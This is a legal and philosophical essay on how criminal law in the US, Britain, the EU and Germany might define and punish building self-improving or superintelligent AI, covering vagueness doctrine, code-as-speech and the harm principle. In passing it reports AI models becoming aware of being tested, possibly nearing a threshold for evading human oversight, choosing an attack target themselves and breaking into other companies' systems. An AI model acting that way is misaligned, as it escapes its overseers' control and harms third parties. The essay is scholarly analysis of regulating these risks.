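In the United States, a criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors to enforce it as they please. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Samuel Johnson faced at least 15 years in prison for possessing a gun, because a federal statute lengthened the sentences of people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The statute counted any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury" as violent. To apply those words, judges had to imagine a typical version of each earlier crime and decide whether it posed that risk. One of Johnson's earlier crimes was possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

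The Court struck the phrase down because judges had no reliable way to decide what the typical crime looked like or how much risk was enough. But Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

On that reasoning, an American court would probably accept an offence of taking a substantial risk with an AI system. The definitions of superintelligence are easier to challenge as vague. Under the American bill, a system can qualify by being capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. No system has done this, so a jury would have to imagine how the attempt would go and how well governments would resist. The jury would at least have a real system to examine, whereas the judges in Johnson's case had to assess a hypothetical offence.

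Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they did them. The European Court of Human Rights also requires crimes to be defined clearly enough for people to work out, with legal advice if necessary, what would make them liable. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), it found no breach in the conviction of a supermarket manager who had sold vitamin C and other products reserved for pharmacies. The legal definition of a medicine was unclear in borderline cases, but the judges expected someone running a business to take advice and realise that he risked prosecution.

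Under that standard, a large AI company would have a weak complaint, though a student with one graphics card would have a stronger one. Even if a British court agreed with the student, it could not strike down an Act of Parliament. It could interpret the Act narrowly or declare that it conflicts with the Convention, but the Act would remain in force after such a declaration.

Article 103(2) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows punishment only if a law defined the offence before the act. This rule lay behind the 2009 decision on hacking tools. It also limits what a legislature can leave to ministers. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down an offence of breaking European beef-labelling rules because the statute let a ministry decide which breaches were crimes. The British bill's power to add accelerants by regulation would be open to a similar objection in Germany.

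### Five ways to draw the line

A definition based on capability is closest to the danger that worries the bills' supporters. But a court would need to know which tasks count, which people to compare the system with, and what tools the system may use during the test. The British draft defines a "material" improvement in a skill as one that an expert would consider meaningful. That definition applies only to the rules on precautions, although the offence that carries a life sentence also uses the word "material".

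Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the American bill would ban. The press release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate gives this objection some support. It states that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and in it Casar promises to halt AI's capacity to develop new AI "instead of humans". That phrase may exclude models that work alongside people, but developers who could face 20 years in prison need to know exactly where the boundary is.

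The best fix is for a regulator to publish the tests and pass marks in advance. The British draft allows this for its listed skills, though the test results would not be conclusive. Developers might then train models to score just below the pass mark, so the regulator would have to keep replacing the tests.

A threshold of computing power, like the one in the American pause, is much easier to apply, but it doesn't show who directs the work. Automated research can consist of thousands of small experiments, each far below the threshold, that show how to train a better model on the same chips. A legislature could partly fix this by applying the threshold to all the computing a developer uses for AI research in a year. Even then, the threshold would be better for deciding who needs permission than for defining the crime.

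The British offence of automating AI research depends instead on how closely people direct it. This addresses the fear that people will lose track of what AI systems are building. But human direction comes in degrees, and a manager can approve a plan without reading it. The statute should therefore define approval. For example, it could require that a named person with the power to reject the plan reviews it and records a decision before the agents begin.

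A law could also consider the developer's goal, which is easy to prove when a company announces it. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards a model that can work as an AI researcher by March 2028. But nearly every laboratory wants AI to speed up its research, and companies could stop announcing their more ambitious plans. The "primarily designed" test for hacking tools has a similar weakness.

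A purpose test works better when the law ties purpose to something a court can observe, such as giving AI agents the power to launch training runs. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court upheld a local law that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with" illegal drugs. A court could apply those words by looking at an item's features and how the shop displayed it.

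A licence offence avoids many of these arguments, because the regulator can tell a developer in writing what it may do. But a licence condition can be vague too. A requirement to "maintain adequate human oversight" would be no clearer than the bills, and the officials who wrote it would in effect be writing criminal law. The legislature should set the main duties itself and punish only people who knowingly break a specific written condition.

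Khanna's plan comes close to this. Common Dreams reports that it would create criminal penalties for developers who disable "safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems", or who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. An engineer knows whether she has switched off the logs, even if people disagree about whether the AI is self-improving. But these penalties would not apply to a company that keeps all its logs on while its agents design the next model, unless that work also needed permission.

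### Three cases under the British wording

The British draft's definition of "material autonomy" depends mainly on whether a person specified or approved the research goals, designs and methods before each material stage. The subsection containing this definition mistakenly refers to itself, when it was presumably meant to refer to the list of research tasks just above it. English courts can correct an obvious slip, but they are more cautious when the correction could send someone to prison. The cases below assume that Parliament has fixed the mistake and that the necessary regulations are in force.

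**A student's automated search.** A student training a small model to recognise birds writes a script that tries 200 combinations of training settings, such as how quickly the model adjusts its weights, and keeps the best one. If the script works through a fixed list, it probably isn't an AI system under the draft, which covers only systems that can adapt their behaviour in ways their developers did not fully specify.

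Many search programs adapt by using early results to choose what to try next. If hers does, it could count as an AI system that optimises another AI system, which is one of the listed research tasks. Her best argument is that she specified the method herself, because she chose the settings, the range for each and the measure of success. A court would probably acquit her, but the draft doesn't make clear that approving a range of values means approving every value in it. It also has no minimum size that would exempt her from having to make this argument.

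If AI writes most of a laboratory's code but a researcher approves each stage of an experiment before it starts, the laboratory does not commit the offence of automating AI research. The AI influences the designs, but it lacks material autonomy because a person has approved them in advance.

It may not matter how carefully the researcher reads the plans. For listed skills such as hacking, clause 5 disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but clause 6, on automated research, has no such wording. A defence lawyer could therefore argue that approving plans without opening them still counts as approval. Adding the phrase from clause 5 to clause 6 would close most of this gap.

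The timing of human approval also matters. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, reports that Google's engineers approve code that AI has generated. If an agent chose the design without instructions, later approval comes too late for the coding stage. But an engineer who reads the code before a training run begins may still have approved that run's methods in time. Whether approval came in time depends on where one stage ends and the next begins, which the draft doesn't define.

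Suppose researchers leave a team of agents working overnight to choose hypotheses, run experiments and build on whatever works. Like the engineers with the train-times chatbot, the researchers approve nothing until they return. If they set this up deliberately, they have almost certainly committed the offence.

They might try to protect themselves by signing a plan that permits "any method likely to reduce the error rate". This probably wouldn't help, because the plan specifies the goal but leaves the agents to choose the methods. Google's engineers already supervise autonomous digital teams in ordinary software work, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026), and a laboratory could easily do the same in AI research.

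The results change with the way the legislature draws the line:

| Test | Student's search | Laboratory with approval | Agents overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Lawful | Lawful unless the model meets the definition | Lawful unless the model meets the definition |
| Computing power | Lawful | Forbidden if the training run is large enough | Forbidden if the training run is large enough |
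| Human direction | Probably lawful | Lawful | Forbidden |
| Purpose of removing human direction | Lawful | Probably lawful | Probably forbidden |
| Licence for large projects | Lawful without a licence | Lawful with a licence | Lawful only if the licence permits unattended research |

### Would current research be an offence?

None of the bills has passed, so none of this research is an offence under them. If the British draft were in force, Google DeepMind would have particular reason to worry because its headquarters are in London.

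Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and found that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. According to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but engineers handed only 11.9% of proposed code changes entirely to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. People also remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

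The figures suggest that most of the work would fall outside the British offence, and that a small but growing share might fall inside it. But the split between 88% and 12% does not match the line between lawful and criminal work. An engineer may specify exactly what a fully delegated change should do, which gives the agent little autonomy. She may also correct the code for an experiment that an agent chose without asking anyone.

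The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express reports METR's main estimate that, since October 2025, the capabilities of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so a threshold based on training compute would have been a poor guide to what had changed.

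Yet people at Anthropic remained in control and mostly used AI as a research assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. AI can therefore double the pace of research without having much "material autonomy". The British offence would not cover a laboratory that progresses quickly but approves every plan in advance, though it would cover a slower one that leaves its agents unsupervised.

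A legislature could make the speed-up itself the test, but prosecutors would struggle to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive on average, far more than the measured doubling in progress. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because of its sample size and framing. Google DeepMind's assessment also drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists.

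Outsiders may not see the best evidence. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the details could help others go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A court could order the company to hand over its records, but jurors would still have to choose between experts' estimates.

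Anthropic's safety policy has its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones.

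An expectation is a sensible trigger for extra precautions but would be a poor basis for a crime. Two companies with the same data could make different forecasts, and the more candid one would incriminate itself. Anthropic's statement also would not prove the British offence, which concerns who directs the research rather than how fast it goes.

OpenAI's plan for an AI researcher could be more incriminating. The British draft describes automated research as an "objective", so a company may count as pursuing it even while its models still need supervision. If OpenAI did a substantial part of that work in Britain, prosecutors could use its announcement of the plan as evidence of what it was trying to build.

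### Learning what a model can do after training it

If the law defines self-improving AI by its capabilities, a developer may learn that a system is forbidden only after building it, because the developer can't test the finished model before training it.

Even then, the tests may not settle whether a model meets the definition. After evaluating Gemini 4 Argon, Google wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, was approaching several danger thresholds, including one for evading human oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this passage in *Gemini 4 Argon* and adds that the model is much more aware than its predecessors of being tested, and that the effect on the results is unclear. Google's uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it wouldn't prove that the model had met a criminal definition.

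A model's abilities can also grow after training ends. Users may find better ways to prompt it or give it new tools, and it may then complete tasks that it failed in the developer's tests. A model that was lawful to build in March could meet the definition by June, even though nobody has changed its weights. A fair law could punish the developer only for what the developer does after learning that the model meets the definition.

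Developers have some warning, because they can test partly trained versions and study the trend from earlier models. Recklessness could therefore cover a company that expects a dangerous result and carries on. Under the British draft, courts would also have to consider any failure to act on warnings or test results. Neither helps much with a company that did not expect its office assistant to be able to run a research programme.

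An order to stop would give that company much clearer notice. Clause 29 of the British draft would let the Home Secretary order a developer to stop an activity when a listed skill in its system reached or approached a level that posed a material risk to national security. The developer need not have broken any law. The order would have to give reasons, identify the activity or system, and last no more than six months unless renewed. Anyone who disobeyed without a reasonable excuse could go to prison for up to two years. Automated AI research is not a listed skill, however, so it could not trigger such an order.

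## Do free speech and academic freedom protect building or publishing an AI model?

American free-speech law strongly protects people who publish AI research or readable source code. It probably gives much weaker protection to people who publish model weights, and very little to a company that trains a model and keeps it. Europeans have a stronger claim to protection for training a model, because European law protects research as well as speech, but governments can still restrict research to prevent serious harm.

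### How code became speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". In the 1990s courts had to decide whether the amendment protects computer code, because the government required a licence to export encryption software and treated posting it online as exporting it.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but government rules required a licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him. The judges held that his source code, the version programmers write and read, was expression, because cryptographers use such code to set out ideas much as mathematicians use equations. They gave no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs. They found the licence rule unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence and applicants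 could not challenge a refusal in court.

Bernstein's victory is not a binding precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the case ended before the rehearing took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The government let him export a printed chapter of his textbook, but said an electronic copy containing the programs would need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges should consider what the code does when deciding how far the government may restrict it. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

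Eric Corley, who published a hackers' magazine, posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs, and a court ordered him to stop posting it or knowingly linking to it. The Second Circuit upheld the order in *Universal City Studios Inc. v. Corley* (2001). The judges agreed that code can be speech, but they found that the law restricted DeCSS because of what it made a computer do, regardless of what a reader might learn from it. They compared this to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be valid even if some of the keys had slogans on them. They reasoned that a blueprint has no effect until someone reads it and acts, whereas a program can take effect at the click of a mouse.

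### What the government must prove

American courts test a law more or less strictly depending on how it affects speech.

| Test | When courts usually apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law restricts speech because of its content | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law has another aim but restricts some speech | A substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and a burden on speech not substantially greater than necessary |
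| Rational basis | The law doesn't restrict speech | A reasonable connection to a legitimate aim |

The government usually loses under strict scrutiny and nearly always wins under the rational basis test. The judges in *Corley* applied intermediate scrutiny.

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people before they publish. Requiring a licence to publish is a prior restraint, whereas punishing someone after publication usually isn't. An offence of acting without a licence is therefore easier to defend when it covers training than when it covers publication. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, nevertheless expect courts to accept a licensing scheme for releasing models if it has procedural safeguards.

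They think a law that classified AI research as secret would be much harder to defend. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction and held that a state may punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they mean to bring about imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. A researcher who posts a hacking model with a technical description isn't urging anyone to break the law, so the state could not punish her for incitement. The state would have to argue, as the government did in *Corley*, that its law targets what the model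 does. If she meant to help a particular attacker, prosecutors could use the ordinary law on aiding crime.

### The 2026 ruling on gun files

New Jersey makes it a crime to send an unlicensed person files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, argued that the law violated the First Amendment.

In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit dismissed a company's First Amendment challenge. It held that the First Amendment covers code only when the use that a law restricts communicates ideas, and that it never covers purely functional code. Courts should consider the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, and how and why they use the code. The company had not explained what its files expressed. The court also said that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware do not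 automatically violate free speech.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the decision improves technology companies' chances of protecting their code, because the judges accepted that some code is speech. But publishers now have to show that their own use of the code is expressive, which the judges in *Junger* did not require.

Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment automatically protects code that communicates, and argued that the appeals courts disagree on this question. The Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, after the Court asked for a response. As of 2 December, the Court had not said whether it would hear the case.

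### Writing, training and publishing

Suppose the programmer writes code to train a hacking model, runs it on rented chips for a month and then posts the finished weights online.

Her training code has a good claim to be speech, because other engineers can read it, criticise it and learn from it. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects such code, though perhaps less strongly in a company than in a university. If she publishes it with a paper explaining her method, her position is close to Bernstein's.

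Running the code looks much more like conduct. The *Corley* judges described a programmer's communication with a computer as "never protected". During the month of training, she is using chips and electricity without telling anyone anything. A law that limits training above a set amount of computing would apply to her regardless of her opinions or the model's output.

The free-speech group FIRE argues in *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* that developers express themselves by choosing training data, fine-tuning the model and filtering its answers. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, compares these choices to the editorial control that the Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies select posts. The *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*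 (2026), which backs Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, makes the same argument about Claude's safeguards.

The free speech argument is convincing when a developer decides that its model should not write propaganda. It is much less convincing for a model's ability to break into a hospital's network, because that ability expresses nothing. The *Anthropic v. DoW Summary Judgment Order* (2026) records that Anthropic won its First Amendment claim, but a court can find that the government retaliated against a company for its statements without deciding whether a model is speech.

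Judges are also limiting the comparison with editors. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* reports that in August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law restricting addictive social media feeds for children. He reasoned that feeds based on a user's behaviour reflect the user's interests rather than the company's judgments.

A better objection is that a government could silence newspapers by banning printing presses. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. If publishing a model is speech, then a ban on training models might burden that speech. But this argument mainly helps developers who plan to publish. A company that trains a model for its own research and never releases it can't easily say the ban stopped it from speaking. Minnesota's tax also singled out the press, while a limit on computing applies to everyone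 who trains large models.

### Are weights speech?

When the programmer posts the weights, she is at least communicating with other people, though she is sending them a list of perhaps billions of numbers. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that this is not speech, because weights mainly tell machines what to do and even an expert cannot read them. He accepts that people can learn from weights, but replies that people can learn from anything. He quotes the law professor Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which is not speech even though the best way to show someone how a new one works is to hand it to them.

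Mark and Scher agree, and compare weights to object code. They overstate how much *Bernstein* supports them, because that panel left the status of object code open. *Corley* also gives the other side some help, because the court found that experienced programmers can read object code. Researchers examine weights to find out how a model works, and they need a copy to do it. A programmer who posted weights for that purpose could argue that she was sharing scientific information.

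Paradis (2024) goes further in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, arguing that language models are themselves speech. Rozenshtein's argument is more convincing than Paradis's for a model built to break into computers. It is weaker for a model trained to reproduce a novelist's style, because users want that model for the words it produces.

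He also recognises two exceptions. If a person posted weights as a protest against AI regulation, the First Amendment would apply, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny. A restriction might also violate users' rights by stopping them from using a model at all. The government briefly did something similar in June 2026, when it used export controls, the same kind of law that Bernstein and Junger challenged, to order Anthropic to keep its most advanced models from foreign nationals. The company disabled access to the models. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a startup that had relied on them. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June.

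### Are a model's answers speech?

If a model's answers are protected speech, a law against building the model could look like a restriction on that speech. Salib (2024) argues that the answers are not protected, because nobody with free-speech rights is communicating when a chatbot produces text. The developer doesn't know what text the chatbot will produce and has no particular message in mind. Chatbots may still help people to speak, but courts review rules on tools for speaking less strictly than rules on speech itself.

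Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They say that a person speaks only if they know what they are saying as they say it, according to an overview in Lawfare. They apply this to every system trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights, as the Columbia Journalism Review explains.

An earlier Lawfare article offers a reply to Salib: a newspaper's publisher doesn't write every story either. The publisher sets the paper's direction by hiring reporters, and an AI company sets its model's direction by choosing data and fine-tuning. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, law professors Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson rely more on the rights of users, who want to receive a model's output and use it for their own speech. This argument is stronger because it holds even if Salib is right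 about developers. The Supreme Court has long protected the right to receive information.

No court has settled the question. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) recounts that in 2025 the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech, and the parties later settled. OpenAI has raised the First Amendment as a defence in a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow, who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, disputes that defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

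Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech matters more for some dangerous abilities than for others. A model that breaks into a network sends commands to computers, so the legality of a ban on building one would hardly depend on the answer. But a model that manipulates people into harmful acts does so by talking to them. The British bill lists both abilities. If Congress copied the list, the rule on manipulation would be far easier to challenge on free speech grounds than the rule on breaking into networks.

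### Does the Constitution favour the distributor?

Bernstein, Junger and Corley all wanted to share code, and the government did not try to punish any of them for writing or running it. The protection they argued for covers communication. Oddly, this means that a company that builds a dangerous model in secret has almost no free-speech defence, while someone who posts the same model publicly has at least an argument. British law on hacking tools, by contrast, is stricter with suppliers than with makers.

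The distributor does have an advantage when publishing papers and source code. If Congress adopted the British supply rule and prosecutors used it against a researcher who had published training code, she could argue that the law punished her for explaining an idea because some readers might misuse it.

The advantage is much smaller for weights. Even if a court accepted that weights are speech, it could uphold a ban on posting them, as the judges did with DeCSS. They stressed that anyone in the world could copy the program within moments of its release, which is just as true of weights. If protecting films from copying is a substantial interest, protecting hospitals from attack must be one too. A programmer who sells her model to a criminal gang to help with an attack has no serious free-speech defence.

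The government would still need evidence, because the *Junger* judges said it must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural". It could probably do this for hacking, because models have already broken into other companies' systems, but it would struggle to do so for a superintelligence that nobody has built. A ban on publication would be easier to support with evidence, because the court could examine a finished model. A ban on training depends more on prediction, but if training is conduct, the government only needs a reasonable basis for the prediction.

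### Europe protects the research as well as the speech

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas. A government can restrict this freedom if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a listed aim such as public safety or preventing crime, and is "necessary in a democratic society". Judges take the last condition to require a pressing social need and a proportionate restriction. They also consider how severe the penalty is.

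The European Court of Human Rights applies Article 10's protection of free expression to scientists. In *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), it ruled for a researcher after Swiss courts had forbidden him to claim that food prepared in microwave ovens was dangerous. The judges thought it mattered little that he held a minority opinion.

Article 10 also covers people who provide the means of sharing information. In 2013 the Court accepted that Sweden had interfered with the free expression of two founders of The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, by convicting them of helping users to infringe copyright. It still rejected their complaint, because Sweden had good reason to protect copyright. Article 10 would probably also apply to someone who posts a model's weights, so the judges wouldn't have to settle whether weights are speech in the American sense. They would mainly have to decide whether the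 conviction and sentence were proportionate. A long prison sentence for publishing a model that had harmed nobody would be hard to justify without strong evidence of grave danger.

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects research more directly. Article 13 states that "scientific research shall be free of constraint" and that academic freedom shall be respected. Article 52 allows limits on these freedoms if they have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and are proportionate and necessary to protect a recognised public interest or other people's rights. The Charter binds EU institutions, and binds member states only when they implement EU law, so it would apply to an EU-wide ban on superintelligence but not to the British bill.

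Germany gives research the strongest protection. Article 5(3) of its Basic Law declares research free and, unlike the rule on ordinary speech, lists no grounds for restricting it. The state can therefore limit research only to protect another constitutional interest, such as human life, and the limit must be proportionate. German courts define research broadly, as a serious and methodical attempt to discover the truth. This covers experiments as well as published results, including those from outside universities. A company that trains a model to test a scientific idea can claim the protection, but one that only builds a product has a weaker claim.

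German law already makes some research a crime. Under the Embryo Protection Act, a scientist who fertilises a human egg for research can go to prison for up to three years, even if nothing leaves the laboratory.

The Federal Constitutional Court has also accepted restrictions on research whose dangers are uncertain. In 2010 it upheld strict rules on genetically modified organisms, including a public register of where people grow them and liability for contaminating neighbouring crops. The judges held that the legislature did not have to wait for scientific proof of harm, because nobody yet knew the long-term effects. A German government could use the same reasoning to defend limits on superintelligence research. But those rules regulated the work rather than banning it, and a criminal ban would need a stronger justification. Punishing the student who lets a program tune her bird-recognition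 model would be especially hard to justify, because stopping her would not make anyone safer.

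## Is it fair to punish people for building a system that has harmed no one?

It is sometimes fair to punish people for building a system that has harmed no one. The usual reason for not punishing the maker of a dangerous tool is that someone else must decide to use it, but this reason doesn't apply to a system that can do harm without any further human decision. The case for punishing people who knowingly create a serious risk with such a system is therefore strong. It is much weaker for junior staff with little control, or for engineers who let AI agents improve a harmless chatbot.

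### From Mill's poisons to modern tests

The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the state may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. He accepted that this includes stopping crimes before they happen. If people only ever used poison for murder, he wrote, it would be right to ban making and selling it. But poisons also have useful purposes, which a ban would prevent. Mill preferred to make sellers record each buyer's name and address, the quantity sold and the stated purpose. This would provide evidence if a buyer committed murder, with very little inconvenience to honest buyers.

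Mill thought governments were far more likely to abuse their power to prevent crime than their power to punish it, because almost anything a free person does can make some crime easier. A general AI model resembles a poison with many good uses, so his argument favours requiring records and setting conditions on its use over banning it. Supporters of a ban can reply that a register of poison sales deters murderers because they fear being caught, but that a register would not restrain an AI system that nobody controls.

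The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's idea in the 1980s. He defined harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, so a shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop has not been harmed in this sense. When conduct only risks harm, Feinberg argued that the worse the possible harm, the less likely it has to be to justify prohibiting the conduct.

Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch start from a similar test in their book *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), which Ferzan (2013) reviews in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*. A legislature weighs how bad and how likely the harm is against the value of the conduct and the loss of freedom, and checks that a ban would respect rights such as privacy and free expression. Simester and von Hirsch think this protects liberty too little, because liberty becomes one more item to weigh. They also require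 that the state be able to attribute the eventual harm fairly to the person it punishes.

The philosopher Douglas Husak observes in *Six Questions About Overcriminalization* (2022) that legislatures increasingly punish people for creating risks instead of waiting for harm. In an earlier article, *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, he proposed five tests for offences that people can commit without harming anyone.

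| Husak's test | How it applies to dangerous AI |
|---|---|
| Causing the feared harm on purpose would itself be a crime | Mass death passes easily, but people losing their jobs to AI does not |
| The person is highly culpable with regard to that harm | Doubtful for developers who hope to avoid it |
| The conduct really makes the harm more likely | Experts disagree |
| The conduct is close enough to the harm | Running a finished system is much closer than publishing a paper |
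| A person who voluntarily gives up can escape liability | A developer who destroys a system before running it should benefit |

Husak was less sure of the last test than of the others, and he did not think passing all five would be enough to justify an offence.

In *Overcriminalization*, a review of Husak's 2008 book of that name, the legal philosopher John Gardner doubted that principles like these would restrain legislators. Husak requires a criminal law to aim at preventing a serious harm or evil, but every legislator believes their bill does so. Gardner would require the law to succeed, and to do so without imposing burdens out of proportion to the harm it prevents. That test would be much harder for a ban on superintelligence to pass, because good intentions would not be enough.

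### When someone else has to choose

If a man carelessly leaves a gun in his car, and a thief steals it and shoots somebody, many people would say that only the thief should answer for the shooting, because he chose to shoot. Duff and Marshall (2015) discuss a similar case in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*.

Simester and von Hirsch defend this view by arguing that each person is responsible for their own acts. They would hold someone responsible for another person's later crime only if they were involved in it in a morally significant way, for example by encouraging it, giving advice, or supplying something whose core function is harmful, such as a military flamethrower but not a car. In borderline cases, they would require the supplier to intend a crime. The Budapest Convention takes a similar approach to hacking tools.

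Malware usually harms people only after someone decides to release it. If the programmer keeps her self-spreading program offline, she can still decide not to release it. Simester and von Hirsch object to banning harmless conduct merely because the person might be tempted to do harm later, since such a ban treats an adult like a child who can't control herself. Andrew Ashworth, a criminal law scholar whom Ferzan quotes, adds that holding people liable early takes away their chance to change their minds and gives the police considerable power.

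Ferzan asks why the same objection does not apply when the programmer already has a criminal plan, since the programmer can still abandon it. Ferzan and her co-author Larry Alexander would let the state stop a person who is preparing a crime. They would punish her only once she had unleashed a risk, meaning she could no longer prevent the harm simply by deciding not to cause it.

Ferzan also doubts that another person's choice should protect the maker so completely. She quotes the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who says nobody is entitled to send a jogger across Central Park at night to buy cigarettes. An attacker would be to blame for any assault, but so would the person who sent the jogger into danger for a trivial reason. On this view, blame depends on whether the risk was justified. A programmer who posts a powerful hacking model for fun could deserve blame even if she hoped nobody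 would misuse it.

### What if nobody has to choose?

Duff and Marshall call a harm direct if it would follow from the conduct without further human actions or unforeseeable events. Their example is a driver who goes round a blind corner on the wrong side of the road. If a car is coming, people could die without anyone else choosing to do wrong.

Alex Sobel, who introduced the British bill, thinks superintelligence would be dangerous in this direct way. In The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he calls such a system "a threat actor in its own right". If he is right, a developer who runs one is more like the reckless driver than the owner of the stolen gun, because there is no one else to blame for the harm.

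An AI system may make the later choice itself, as OpenAI's models did when they selected Hugging Face as a target, but that is a poor reason to excuse the people who ran it. People blame the thief because he can answer for what he did. Duff and Marshall point out that it is harder to shift responsibility onto a young child who finds the gun, and current law treats an AI system as even less responsible than a child.

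This argument best justifies punishing a developer who gives a dangerous system access to the internet, or sets it to work on its own successor. A researcher who publishes a training method is much further from the harm, because other people must still decide to use the method. So are the security engineers who improve a model's hacking ability, if the model can do nothing until a person runs it. The British draft could punish these engineers for facilitating superintelligence, although the law usually protects a toolmaker when another person must decide to use the tool.

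Deciding when to punish is also harder with AI than with malware. The programmer knows when she releases her self-spreading program, but an AI developer may think she can still switch off a system that has already copied itself elsewhere. Under Alexander and Ferzan's rule, the state would wait until she has unleashed the risk, but she may not know that she has done so, and by then it may be too late to prevent the harm. A legislature therefore has a good reason to criminalise an earlier step that everyone can recognise, such as starting a training run without permission, although this will punish some people who still had full control of their systems.

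### How likely does the disaster have to be?

The argument so far assumes that a superintelligent system would probably be dangerous, which many people dispute. When the House of Lords debated an international moratorium in January 2026, members cited widely differing views on the risk and the timing (Hansard, 2026). Lord Strasburger cited reviews of expert opinion that put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5% to 20%, and said that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation. Lord Tarassenko contrasted the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks superintelligence is much closer than many believe, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is a long way off.

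AI has advanced quickly since that debate, which weakens the prediction of a long wait but does not show whether people would lose control of the resulting systems. The percentages are also judgements about AI as a whole, whereas a criminal court would have to judge one defendant's project.

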